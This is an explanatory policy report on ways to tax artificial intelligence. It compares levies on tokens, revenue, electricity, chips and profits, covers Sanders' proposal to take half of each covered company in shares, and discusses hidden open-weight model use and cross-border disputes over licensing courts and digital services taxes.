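Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the last method would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems with the first two. But a percentage tax may not require much counting of tokens. A tax office that knows a developer received $4 billion from customers can charge 3% without knowing how many tokens the developer sold. Counting matters more for free services and for use inside the developer's own company.

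Defining AI revenue is difficult too. A company that sells office software for $30 a month and adds an AI assistant at no extra charge could attribute $1 or $15 of the price to the assistant. Under a 3% levy on AI revenue, it would owe 3 cents or 45 cents per customer each month.

Faivre and Cen (2026) examine the problem of defining the taxable activity in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. One company may collect data, another may train a model, and a third may adapt the model for hospitals. Lawmakers who want to tax "AI developers" have to decide whether the third company is one. Taxing adaptation may lead that company to use an unmodified model that suits patients less well, while exempting adaptation may lead developers to describe more of their work that way.

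Faivre and Cen suggest holding companies to their own advertising, so that a company selling an "AI product" pays the AI tax on it. This would be easy to administer, and it might discourage exaggerated claims about AI. However, a company could avoid the tax by advertising the same product as "smart software". Faivre and Cen also suggest taxing quantities that officials can already observe, such as electricity use or unusually high profits, even if these match the intended activity less closely.

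Under the House bill, a company that runs an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This definition is particularly difficult to apply because an employer that adopts a model and cuts 50 jobs a year later could blame falling sales.

### Consumers or businesses?

Steyer's campaign said his charge would apply to corporate use and not to consumers. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), the economists Korinek and Lockwood instead recommend taxing a consumer's chatbot but exempting AI that a business uses to make something else.

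Taxing business purchases can make production wasteful. Suppose a factory can plan its deliveries with AI for $100 or with older software for $105. A 10% tax on AI raises its cost to $110, so the factory chooses the older software. The economy uses $5 more of resources for the same result, and the government collects no tax on AI from the factory. A value-added tax largely avoids this problem by letting businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy.

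Supporters of taxing business use instead want to offset a tax system that encourages employers to replace people. If an employer pays $8 in payroll tax on $100 of wages, a worker costs $108. The employer will prefer an AI system that costs $106, even though the worker costs less before tax. A 3% tax on the system would raise its cost to $109.18, so the employer would keep the worker.

But the tax protects a job only when the AI system costs almost as much as the worker. If the system costs $10, a 3% tax raises that to $10.30 and the employer still replaces the worker. The tax would therefore save few of the jobs that AI can do very cheaply, although it would still raise money for people who lose them.

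Korinek and Lockwood's exemption would eliminate most of the charge's revenue if businesses bought most AI services. If a developer earned $80 billion from businesses and $20 billion from consumers, a 3% charge would raise $3 billion without the exemption and $600 million with it.

### Chips and data centres

Electricity is easier to measure than tokens because data centres already have meters. Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. US Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a federal tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She estimates it would raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

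The operator of the data centre would pay. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe

$$100{,}000\ \text{kW} \times 8{,}760\ \text{hours} \times \$0.01 = \$8.76\text{m}$$

A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise a data centre's power bill by 12.5% if its electricity otherwise cost 8 cents. But the meter does not show what the electricity is for, so a data centre that stores hospital records or streams films would pay the same rate as one that trains AI models. The distinction can be unclear even within a single company. Faivre and Cen ask whether a search engine's electricity counts as AI use if people's searches later help to train a model.

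Operators could respond by using more efficient chips, which would reduce both the tax they pay and the strain on the power grid. That is good if the tax is meant to save electricity, but less good if it is meant to share the gains from AI. Irwin and colleagues make a similar point about taxing computation. If a developer produces the same output with half the computation, it pays half the tax, although the output is worth as much as before.

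Operators could also build elsewhere. Someone in Virginia can use a model that runs in another state or country without noticing the difference, so a high electricity tax in one place may mainly move the data centres.

Ohio uses a charge that is harder to reduce. Its utilities regulator requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. This protects other customers from paying for power lines that a data centre asked for and then did not need. The charge compensates for that cost but does not give the public a share of AI profits.

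The United States has also used export controls to collect money on chips. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences. The government could enforce the deal by refusing licences, much as a patent owner can seek an injunction. But the charge applied only to sales that needed a licence, and it was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. China could also respond by buying or making other chips.

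Korinek and Lockwood advise against taxing computing power for now, comparing such a tax to one on steel during the industrial revolution. They object to taxing the equipment itself because this discourages companies from building it. They are more open to taxing a chipmaker's profits if these are far higher than was needed to make its investment worthwhile.

### Profits and rents

Korinek and Lockwood's advice rests on a formal model in a technical paper, Korinek and Lockwood (2026). The model shows why governments that rely on taxing wages may have to change. The most that a tax on wages can raise, as a share of the economy's output, is

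$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

where *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and *ε* measures how much people reduce their work when taxes cut their pay. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital receives a third of income, the limit is 50% of output. If AI raises capital's share to 80%, the limit falls to about 18%. Output might grow enough for the government to collect more dollars than before, but it would have a smaller part of the economy to work with.

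Korinek and Lockwood would replace this revenue mainly with taxes on consumption, because ordinary taxes on capital discourage saving. Someone with $100 can spend it now or invest it for 30 years at 5% and have $432. A 25% consumption tax reduces what either sum can buy by a fifth, so investing is as worthwhile as before. A 40% tax on investment returns lowers the yearly return to 3%, which leaves only $243 after 30 years. Consumption taxes would have to be high, though, and Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all American taxes would take a flat rate of about 37.5%.

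They make an exception for economic rents, which are returns above what an investor needs to go ahead. If a developer would build a model for a $10 billion profit but makes $50 billion, the government can tax part of the extra $40 billion and the developer will still build the model.

The difficulty is that a reward for taking a risk can look like a rent. Imagine that five developers each spend $10 billion, and one of them succeeds and receives $50 billion. Before anyone knows the winner, each can expect to receive a fifth of $50 billion, or $10 billion, and just breaks even. The winner's gain of $40 billion looks enormous, but a 50% tax on it would reduce each developer's expected receipts to $6 billion, and nobody would invest. The government could prevent this by refunding half of each loser's $10 billion loss:

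$$0.2 \times \$30\text{bn} + 0.8 \times \$5\text{bn} = \$10\text{bn}$$

The tax would collect $20 billion from the winner and pay $20 billion to the four losers, so it would raise nothing. That is the right result because the industry as a whole had earned no rent. If the winner had received $100 billion instead, the same tax would have raised $25 billion.

Governments already tax company profits, and OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains. The US federal government expects to raise only $404 billion from corporate taxes in 2026, compared with $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited by Bloomberg Government.

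Multinational companies can also move their profits. An AI developer might transfer its model to a subsidiary in a country with low taxes, then pay the subsidiary for the right to use it. If the developer has revenue of $20 billion in one country, spends $5 billion there and pays the subsidiary $14 billion, it reports a profit of $1 billion instead of $15 billion. A tax on revenue avoids this problem, but companies that lose money also have to pay it.

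Foreign ownership makes the problem worse for countries that use AI but do not develop it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy where AI's owners can be abroad. In the scenario where automation makes AI increasingly profitable, foreigners eventually own nearly all of the country's capital. The government can still tax what residents buy, but it has much less domestic profit to tax.

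Growiec and colleagues want the income from capital spread widely, and they favour taxing the capital itself or giving everyone a share of that capital. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that computers and robots are the scarce part of production, so a tax on software alone would reach only a small part of the income.

The apparent disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is partly about timing. Their advice is for a period when people still consume most of what the economy produces. They also consider a later economy in which AI systems own the capital and reinvest most of the output, leaving little human consumption to tax. In their simplest version, the best tax on that capital depends only on how patient people are. If people value next year's consumption at 96% of this year's, the government should take 4% of the capital each year and leave the rest to grow.

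### Half of the company in shares

Sanders introduced his bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, in June 2026. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) records that it went to the Senate Finance Committee the same day. Each company covered by the bill would issue the government enough new shares to give it 50% ownership. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, leaving its existing shareholders with half of the company.

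The tax applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. The bill covers data centres, advanced robotics, models that took at least 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train, and computing equipment for AI, including networking and data storage products. A company that sells $250 million of network switches a year to AI data centres would have to hand over half its shares. The bill is therefore much broader than Osmonbekov's description of it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

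A company worth $2 billion owes nothing if its AI sales are $199 million, but gives up half its shares if they are $201 million. A company near the threshold would therefore have a strong reason to delay a few sales until January. Splitting into two smaller companies would not help, because the bill counts companies under common control together.

Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. The AI company could not own shares in a non-AI business, lend to it, or share directors with it. Google, for example, uses AI in search, advertising and email, so it would be hard to decide where to divide the company, let alone do it in 90 days.

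The bill has stronger sanctions than most of the voluntary schemes proposed for AI. A company that hands over too few shares would owe enough shares to give the government 60%. A company that moves its headquarters abroad would generally still count as American if its old shareholders own most of it, or if its managers and a large part of its business stay in the United States. Large customers would have to report what they buy from AI companies, which would help officials find sellers that have not complied.

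Taking payment in shares has practical advantages. Officials only have to count shares, and a developer with no profits and little cash can still pay. Moving profits to a foreign subsidiary does not help the company, because the government owns half of the parent. The tax also reaches gains that the income tax misses. ITEP, an American tax policy institute, points out that shareholders owe no income tax on a rise in the value of their shares until they sell them.

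*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by Bearer-Friend and Polcz, cites a precedent for a tax paid in company shares. In 1929, the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose proposal Sanders adopted, also want the public to have votes. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit.

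Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. The government also buys from these companies, taxes them and may prosecute them. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports DeHaven's further objection that Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while this fund would take shares from private owners.

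The commission's members would serve five-year terms, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. This would give them some independence, but they would still be responsible for both public safety and the fund's finances, which would conflict if, for example, a dangerous product would raise the value of the fund by $100 billion. The bill also forbids the commission from coordinating competitors' conduct. But the government would own half of each competitor, so it would gain little when one took customers from another by cutting prices.

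A company would have to match any shares it issued later with an equal number for the government, even though Sanders calls the tax one-time. This could discourage useful investment. Suppose investors put $100 million of new money into a company, which uses it to create $150 million of value. The government contributes nothing but receives half of that value, so private shareholders put in $100 million and get $75 million, a loss of $25 million. If the company uses its own profits instead, private shareholders bear only half the cost, so they put in $50 million and gain $25 million. Large companies could adapt by borrowing or reinvesting profits, but this would be much harder for a young company without profits.

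Korinek and Lockwood see a similar tension in any tax on existing wealth. An unexpected tax cannot discourage investments already made, but it may lead investors to expect another one, and a company approaching the $200 million threshold would know about the tax in advance. They are more favourable to public funds that use tax revenue to buy shares.

### Who bears the cost

As with royalties, the party that sends in a tax may recover the cost from someone else. In a competitive market, the buyers' part of a small tax is roughly

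$$\frac{e_s}{e_s+e_d}$$

where *e<sub>s</sub>* and *e<sub>d</sub>* measure how strongly sellers and buyers respond to a change in price. If sellers respond three times as strongly as buyers, the price rises by 37.5 cents for a levy of 50 cents, and the developer absorbs the other 12.5 cents. If buyers respond three times as strongly because they can easily do without the service, the numbers are reversed.

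The cost of an electricity tax may pass through several companies, each of which may absorb some of it. The data centre raises its charges to the AI developer, the developer raises its prices to a bank, and the bank raises its customers' fees slightly. A tax paid in shares falls mainly on existing shareholders, who cannot avoid it by raising prices because the government would also own half of any extra profit. Some of those shareholders are pension funds, so part of the cost would fall on people who do not think of themselves as AI investors.

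Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a research group, told Bloomberg Government that a new tax on AI would be regressive and reach consumers through higher prices. He would extend existing value-added taxes to digital services they don't cover. But whether a tax hurts poorer people also depends on how the government spends the money. Suppose a household with an income of $20,000 spends $200 a year on AI and one with $200,000 spends $1,000. If buyers bear the full cost of a 3% tax, the poorer household pays $6 and the richer one $30, so the poorer household pays a larger share of its income. If the government then divides the $36 equally between them, the poorer household ends up $12 better off and the richer one $12 worse off.

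Irwin and colleagues argue that taxing AI where people use it would let countries without AI companies benefit. Those countries' governments would gain revenue, but their residents may be the ones who pay it. If Kenya charged 10% on a $20 subscription and the developer raised its Kenyan price to $22, the money would come entirely from Kenyans. The tax would reduce the developer's profit only to the extent that the developer kept its price below $22, perhaps because it would otherwise lose too many customers.

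### Innovation and competitiveness

Critics expect AI taxes to slow useful investment or send it abroad. Some want to rule these taxes out in advance. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) announced that the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model laws for state legislators, had adopted a text to stop states from taxing AI less favourably than other technologies.

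Research on older technologies gives the worry some support. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that high taxes reduce innovation and influence where inventors and companies locate. However, a tax on customers' use does not depend on where the developer is. A developer that moves from California to Singapore still owes the same American tax on its American sales. Taxes on data centres are much easier to avoid by moving.

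Another objection is that a tax would interrupt the growth in AI use that comes from falling prices. Irwin and colleagues reply that governments could exempt small companies and wait until AI profits are very large. Waiting would protect young companies, but it would also give successful ones time to become politically powerful. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions, while the people who would benefit from the tax are numerous and poorly organised.

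The economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that a special tax is needed. He told Bloomberg Government that AI will still produce income and consumption, which governments already know how to tax. He is right that general taxes avoid having to define AI. But governments must be able to tax the income in practice, and Bearer-Friend told the same publication that corporate income tax does not work for large multinationals.

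The rate of a tax or levy matters as much as the decision to impose it. A 3% charge on a $1 million AI contract adds at most $30,000, which is unlikely to stop a project that saves a company $5 million. Taking half of a company's shares discourages people far more from starting a company.

### Paying the money out

The House bill would spend its tax revenue on grants from a new Work Protection Administration to local governments, schools, nonprofits and others, which would hire people in areas such as child care and housing. If the tax applied to $100 billion of AI revenue, a 3% rate would raise $3 billion, enough to pay for 37,500 jobs at $80,000 each. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment would put about 1.7 million Americans out of work, so even a much higher tax rate would replace only a small part of the lost jobs unless AI revenue grew enormously.

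Divided equally among 340 million Americans, the same $3 billion would be about $9 each. Sanders' fund could pay far more because its base is the whole value of the companies. A summary of his bill, also titled *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, estimates that the fund would hold shares worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would give

$$\frac{\$7\text{tn} \times 0.05}{340\text{m}} \approx \$1{,}030$$

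per person. The estimate uses current share prices, which would probably fall if investors learned that they were about to lose half their ownership and share control with the government.

The fund would also need $350 billion in cash every year. Since it would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends to provide that much, and many growing technology companies pay little or nothing. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments, but Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that it could sell some regularly or that the government could borrow against them. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, a 50% stake would fall to about 30% after ten years, unless it received new shares.

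Sanders' model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state set up 50 years ago with income from oil. It invests the money and pays residents a yearly dividend:

| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

Alaska has shown that a government can pay nearly every resident a cash dividend for decades without asking who contributed what. But the dividend is a poor replacement for lost wages because the amount is unpredictable. A family of four received $13,136 in 2022 and only $4,000 in 2025.

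The size of the dividend also depends on politics. The Alaska fund has more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. That is nearly six times the roughly $20,600 per American that Sanders' fund would have, yet Alaska's 2025 dividend was slightly less than the $1,030 that Sanders' fund might pay. Alaska's legislature spends much of the fund's earnings on public services. Under Sanders' bill, Congress could also use the money for health care, education or housing, and would have to approve the spending before anyone received a payment.

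## Where collection fails: hidden use and foreign courts

A patent owner can buy a phone and test it, but a tax office may have nothing to test if a company runs an AI model on a private server. Airbnb uses customised versions of Qwen, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. It runs them on servers in the United States and has paid no Chinese developer for them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A 3% tax on developers' revenue would collect nothing from this use.

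These details come from an investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, whose Republican chairs published their report in November 2026. Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), in the cybersecurity publication The Record, counts 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. The chairs want American companies to use American models instead of Chinese ones, which gives them a reason to make Chinese models look widespread and dangerous. But their figures on use came from the companies themselves.

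### How much use is hidden?

The chairs found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also calls the adoption of open models inherently hard to measure.

Downloads are the easiest thing to count, but a tax office could not work out a bill from them because they don't measure how much a model is used. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reported more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's (Zhang (2026), *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google*). These figures show that Qwen is popular, but a computer may download the same model every time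 it restarts, while a company that downloads a model once can use it for years.

Spending is a poor guide too. The delivery company DoorDash told the investigators that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000. Together they may have cost as little as $125,000. Three percent of that is $3,750, and an audit could easily cost more.

Companies often have a much stronger reason than avoiding tax to run their own models. Suppose a company pays a developer $10 million a year, then switches to an open-weight model that costs $2 million a year to run on rented servers. A 3% tax on the developer's revenue then collects $300,000 less a year. But the switch saves the company $8 million a year, so it would have switched without the tax, and cutting the tax rate would not bring that revenue back.

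Some of this use may become visible again if developers start charging for it. The chairs report that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that expects payment has a reason to look for users who have not paid, and officials could tax the payments it receives.

### Copied models, hidden components and internal use

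A developer can train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation. The House chairs, citing federal investigations, accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models and reproduce some of their abilities. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Washington confronts China's open-source models* that American AI companies regard the resulting models as "essentially stolen goods".

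Suppose a company buys $5 million worth of answers from another developer's model and trains its own model on them. Its customers then use the new model for work that would have cost them $1 billion on the original. A 3% tax on the original developer's revenue collects $150,000 from the sale of the answers, but none of the $30 million it would have collected had the later work been done on the original model. A windfall clause signed by the original developer would not cover the other company's profits either.

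But a tax on whoever runs or sells a model also applies to the copy, and officials do not have to prove where the copy's abilities came from. That would be hard to prove, because the internet now contains so much AI-written text that a developer's model could end up resembling another by accident.

A model can also be part of a product with a different name. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

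A tax on the finished product would still collect money in a case like this, though it could tax the same model twice. If a model supplier charges $20 and the product maker charges its customer $100, a 3% tax on each sale collects $3.60. Value-added taxes avoid this by crediting the seller for tax paid earlier in the chain, which would reduce the total to $3. The product maker would have to name its supplier to claim the 60 cents, so the credit would also give it a reason to disclose the model.

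A developer that uses its own model internally makes no sale. The House bill deals with this by taxing the market value of the tokens a developer processes, but an unreleased model has no market price. If such a model processes 50 trillion tokens a year, a 2% tax comes to $10 million at a price of $10 per million tokens and $1 million at a price of $1. The developer would argue for the lower price, and officials would have trouble finding a comparable model to prove it wrong.

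### Who could still pay

For each kind of hidden use, someone other than the model's developer may be easier to charge:

| Hidden use | Possible collection point | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on rented servers | Cloud provider | It may not know what customers run |
| Open-weight model on a company's own servers | Chip seller or large business user | Chips bought before the levy |
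| Model trained on another model's answers | Company that runs or sells the copy | Sellers abroad |
| Model inside another product | Seller of the finished product | Working out the AI's share of the price |
| Developer's internal use | Chip seller, or the developer's shareholders through a tax paid in shares | No market price for an unreleased model |

Cloud providers already bill customers for every hour of computing, so they could add a levy to the invoice. But the same chips can run a chatbot or forecast the weather. A government could charge for all computing and refund customers who show that they did not use it for AI, as some European countries refund hospitals that have paid the copying levy. If a company rented servers abroad to avoid the levy, the government could make it report and pay the charge itself, as many countries with a value-added tax do with businesses that import services.

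A levy on chips can be collected without knowing how the buyer uses them. A 3% levy on a $30,000 chip is $900. If the chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and works half the time for four years, it produces about 63 billion tokens, so the levy comes to 1.4 cents per million. A buyer cannot avoid the levy by switching to another model, but a company that bought its chips before the levy began owes nothing on them. The levy is also the same however much a chip is used.

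Large business users are the best source of information about their own AI use. DoorDash could tell Congress which models it had approved and roughly what they cost, so at least some companies keep the records an auditor would need. For security reasons, the House chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. A tax office could use the same list.

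An auditor would need access to the company's cloud invoices, chip purchases, electricity bills and server logs, and could compare the use a company reports with what its equipment can do:

$$\text{possible output} = \text{chips} \times \text{tokens per second} \times \text{seconds in use}$$

A company with 100 chips that each produce 1,000 tokens a second could produce about 1.6 trillion tokens a year if the chips ran half the time. If it reported 200 billion, the auditor would ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The check is only approximate, because a small model may produce ten times as many tokens as a large one on the same chip. It could expose a data centre missing from the accounts, but not under-reporting of 20%.

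These audits make sense only for large users. If an audit costs $50,000 and the levy is 3%, auditing a company that spends $100,000 a year on AI could recover at most $3,000 for that year. A company that spends $10 million owes $300,000, which is worth checking. Exempting small users would lose some revenue, but probably less than it would cost to find them.

### One country's court, the whole world's price

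Auditors can inspect records only where a government or court can compel a company to produce them. Patent law has a similar territorial limit. An appeals court excluded most of Marvell's foreign chips from Carnegie Mellon's award. For standard-essential patents, courts got around this limit by setting worldwide royalty rates. The UK Supreme Court approved this in *Unwired Planet v Huawei* in August 2020, and China's highest court followed, according to RPX's *Top SEP Venues Spar over Anti-Suit Injunctions and Jurisdiction*.

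In 2023 a court in Chongqing set worldwide terms for Nokia's patents in a dispute with the phone maker Oppo, although Nokia objected. Freshfields notes that no American court has set worldwide FRAND terms without both sides' consent.

If several courts can set a worldwide price, each company will want to sue first in the country where it expects the best result. In Tesla's case against Avanci, the UK Supreme Court accepted such forum shopping as "an inherent consequence" of letting national courts set worldwide terms.

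The dispute between Samsung and ZTE shows how much the choice of court can be worth. Courts in England, Germany and China ruled on a worldwide licence within days of one another in spring 2026. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) reports that the English court ordered Samsung to pay $392 million, while the court in Munich would have set $640 million. The English judge relied on ZTE's 2020 licence to Apple and adjusted its price upwards, partly because US sanctions had put ZTE under financial pressure when it signed. That licence was not in evidence in Munich. The Munich judges instead assumed a total royalty of 8% for all mobile patents, without citing evidence for that figure, and applied it to an average phone price of $170 and ZTE's 5.7% share:

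$$\$170 \times 0.08 \times 0.057 \approx \$0.775 \text{ per phone}$$

They then adjusted this for Samsung's large sales volume, its conduct in the negotiations and other factors.

The English and German figures differ by $248 million. If suing early raised its chance of getting the German price from 50% to 90%, ZTE would gain about $99 million on average, far more than most lawsuits cost. Samsung would have the same incentive to reach the English court first.

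### Orders against foreign lawsuits

A court cannot order a foreign court to stop a case, but it can issue an anti-suit injunction, which orders one of the companies to drop the case and fines it for refusing. In 2020 a court in Wuhan issued one against InterDigital, which had sued the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi in India. The penalty for disobeying was 1 million yuan a day, according to China IPR's *China’s ASI Strategic Retreat and WTO Compliance* (2026). That is roughly $50 million a year. Courts in Delhi and Munich responded by ordering Xiaomi not to enforce the Chinese order.

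An American judge used this tactic before China did, stopping Motorola from enforcing a German sales ban in Microsoft's case against it. The threat works best against a company with money or customers in the country that issues the order. A patent owner with no business in China could ignore a Chinese fine more easily than one that licenses most Chinese phone makers.

Courts can also undermine one another without forbidding a lawsuit. English judges have ruled that a willing patent owner should grant an interim licence, which lets the user keep selling while the court works out the final price. Such a licence removes much of the pressure to settle that a German injunction would put on the user. According to RPX, the Munich court responded by warning that users who seek these licences in England would face injunctions in Germany.

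Courts still issue anti-suit injunctions in other kinds of cases. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Antisuit Injunctions Have Not Gone Away* (2026) describes one that a Texas judge issued in June 2026 against several Chinese companies in a dispute over garden hoses. The companies had sued in Guangdong, where the court would have had to decide whether they infringed an American patent. The judge wrote that this would frustrate American policy.

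### The EU and China at the WTO

The EU complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about Chinese anti-suit injunctions on 18 February 2022. It relied mainly on TRIPS, the WTO agreement that sets minimum standards for protecting intellectual property. The WTO panel agreed that China had a policy of issuing these injunctions but rejected most of the EU's claims, according to JD Supra's *EU v China*.

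Appeals would normally go to the WTO's Appellate Body, but the United States has prevented it from working for years by blocking the appointment of members (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). The EU and China instead used an alternative appeals arrangement that both belong to.

On 21 July 2025 the arbitrators largely reversed the panel's decision. They ruled that WTO members must follow TRIPS "without frustrating the functioning" of other members' systems for protecting intellectual property. China's policy broke this rule because it stopped patent owners from enforcing foreign patents in the countries that had granted them. Wolters Kluwer's *The WTO arbitration decision against China* points out that the same reasoning could apply to orders from courts in Germany, Britain or the United States.

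China then told the WTO that it had withdrawn the policy, citing a notice its highest court issued on 23 September 2025. The European Commission is still monitoring compliance because the policy was never written down, according to EU Reporter's *Following WTO ruling favourable to EU, China announces withdrawal* (2026). China IPR notes that Chinese authorities have not publicly rejected the legal basis for the orders.

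The award seems to have had some effect, but it did not end the practice. In 2026 a court in Jiangsu barred the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia from bringing intellectual property claims anywhere in the world against its breakaway Chinese subsidiary. This appears to be the first Chinese order of the kind since 2020, according to Comparative Patent Remedies. In early November a Dutch court barred the subsidiary from enforcing the Jiangsu order in the EU. The Jiangsu order suggests that Chinese judges still think they can issue such orders, though one order in a trademark dispute does not prove that China has revived its policy.

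The award has critics outside China. The South Centre's *WTO arbitration on China’s standard patents policy threatens TRIPS balance* (2026) argues that it departs from earlier readings of TRIPS and leaves countries less room to choose their own policies. This may be a concern for developing countries that want their courts to limit what foreign patent owners can charge.

A second EU complaint challenges Chinese courts' power to set worldwide licensing terms, including prices, without both parties' consent. The WTO set up a panel on 19 March 2026 to decide the case, which was still pending in October. In EEAS's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Special DSB Meeting, 19 March 2026* (2026), the EU argues that such rulings stop owners from enforcing or freely licensing their patents outside China.

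Wolters Kluwer's *Questions for DG Trade as DS632 heads to a WTO Panel* finds the EU's position hard to reconcile with European court practice. The CJEU has ruled that a court in an EU company's home country can decide whether the company infringed a patent granted outside the EU. German courts ban a company's products unless it accepts a worldwide licence, which comes close to imposing worldwide terms. A patent owner may also have consented already by promising ETSI to license everyone on FRAND terms.

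The last argument is the hardest for the EU to answer, because someone has to decide what the promise requires. But the promise does not specify that this should happen in Chongqing or London. If the EU wins, the English courts' practice of setting worldwide rates could be open to a similar complaint.

Arbitration avoids this problem if both sides agree to it. In September 2026 the English Court of Appeal accepted arbitration as a way to settle worldwide terms when the patent owner asks for it, according to WilmerHale's *English Court of Appeal Approves Choice of Arbitration as Global (F)RAND Venue* (2026). The scholar Francisco Hernández Fernández favours agreed procedures and coordination between existing institutions over a single world rate-setter. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Hernández on Judicial Extraterritoriality* (2026) supports his call for courts to adopt similar methods. Similar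 methods would reduce the advantage of suing first, even if every court could still set a worldwide price.

India's proposed licence for AI training could lead to the same kind of dispute, because it would charge developers a share of their worldwide revenue for using copyrighted works. Other countries might complain that India was setting the price of rights they had granted. An ordinary tax on AI sales would probably avoid a complaint under TRIPS, since it does not depend on intellectual property, but other countries could retaliate with tariffs.

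### Taxing companies where their users are

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has an office or other fixed place of business there. A company can sell advertising or software to millions of people without one. France responded in 2019 with a digital services tax, which takes 3% of large companies' revenue from certain online services to French users. Britain introduced a 2% tax in 2020. Both taxes apply mainly to online marketplaces, social media, search and advertising, so a country that wanted to tax chatbot subscriptions this way would usually have to broaden the definition of taxable services.

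More than 130 countries agreed on a replacement in 2021 in talks led by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. It would apply to companies with more than €20 billion in revenue and a profit margin above 10%. Countries where such a company has customers could tax a quarter of its profit above that margin, in proportion to their share of sales. Leaving out some adjustments, a country would collect

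$$t \times 0.25 \times (m - 0.10) \times S$$

where *t* is its tax rate, *m* is the company's worldwide profit margin and *S* is the company's sales in the country. With a 25% tax rate, a 40% margin and $2 billion in sales, the country would collect $37.5 million. A 3% digital services tax on the same sales would collect $60 million. At this tax rate, the OECD plan raises more only if the company's margin is above 58%, and it raises nothing from a developer that loses money.

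The plan has not taken effect. Negotiators published a treaty text in October 2023 but missed their June 2024 deadline for signing it. Countries that are home to most of the companies the treaty covers must ratify it, and so many of those companies are American that it cannot take effect without the United States. In January 2025 President Trump declared that earlier American commitments to the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States.

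The United States has also threatened countries that act alone. In 2020 it announced 25% tariffs on $1.3 billion of French goods, which would have cost up to $325 million a year. It suspended them before they took effect, and France kept its tax.

On 29 June 2025, Canada announced that it would repeal its 3% digital services tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The tax reached back to 2022, and companies owed the first payments on 30 June. Canada's parliamentary budget officer had expected it to raise C$7.2 billion over five years, or about C$1.4 billion a year. Canada sells more than C$500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so losing even 1% of those sales would have cost its exporters over C$5 billion in revenue. The talks resumed, but Trump ended them again in October over a television advertisement.

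India abolished its digital levies in 2024 and 2025. Britain kept its digital tax, which brings in several hundred million pounds a year, when it made a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. American threats do not always succeed, but they work well against countries that sell much of what they make to the United States.

In August 2025 Trump also threatened to restrict exports of American technology and chips to countries that kept digital taxes. For a country that wants to run AI models on its own servers, losing access to chips could be worse than a tariff.

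### What a country without a leading developer could collect

Suppose two million people in a country of 50 million each pay a foreign developer $20 a month, giving it $480 million a year in revenue there. A 3% digital services tax would raise $14.4 million, or 29 cents per resident. Adding a 15% value-added tax to the price would raise $72 million if no one cancelled, but the subscribers would pay it.

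About 170 countries have a value-added tax, according to Bloomberg Government. The tax applies to domestic and foreign sellers alike, so it is less likely to provoke retaliation than a tax aimed at a few American companies. It is the easiest way for most countries to collect money from AI use, though it takes little from the developer's profits.

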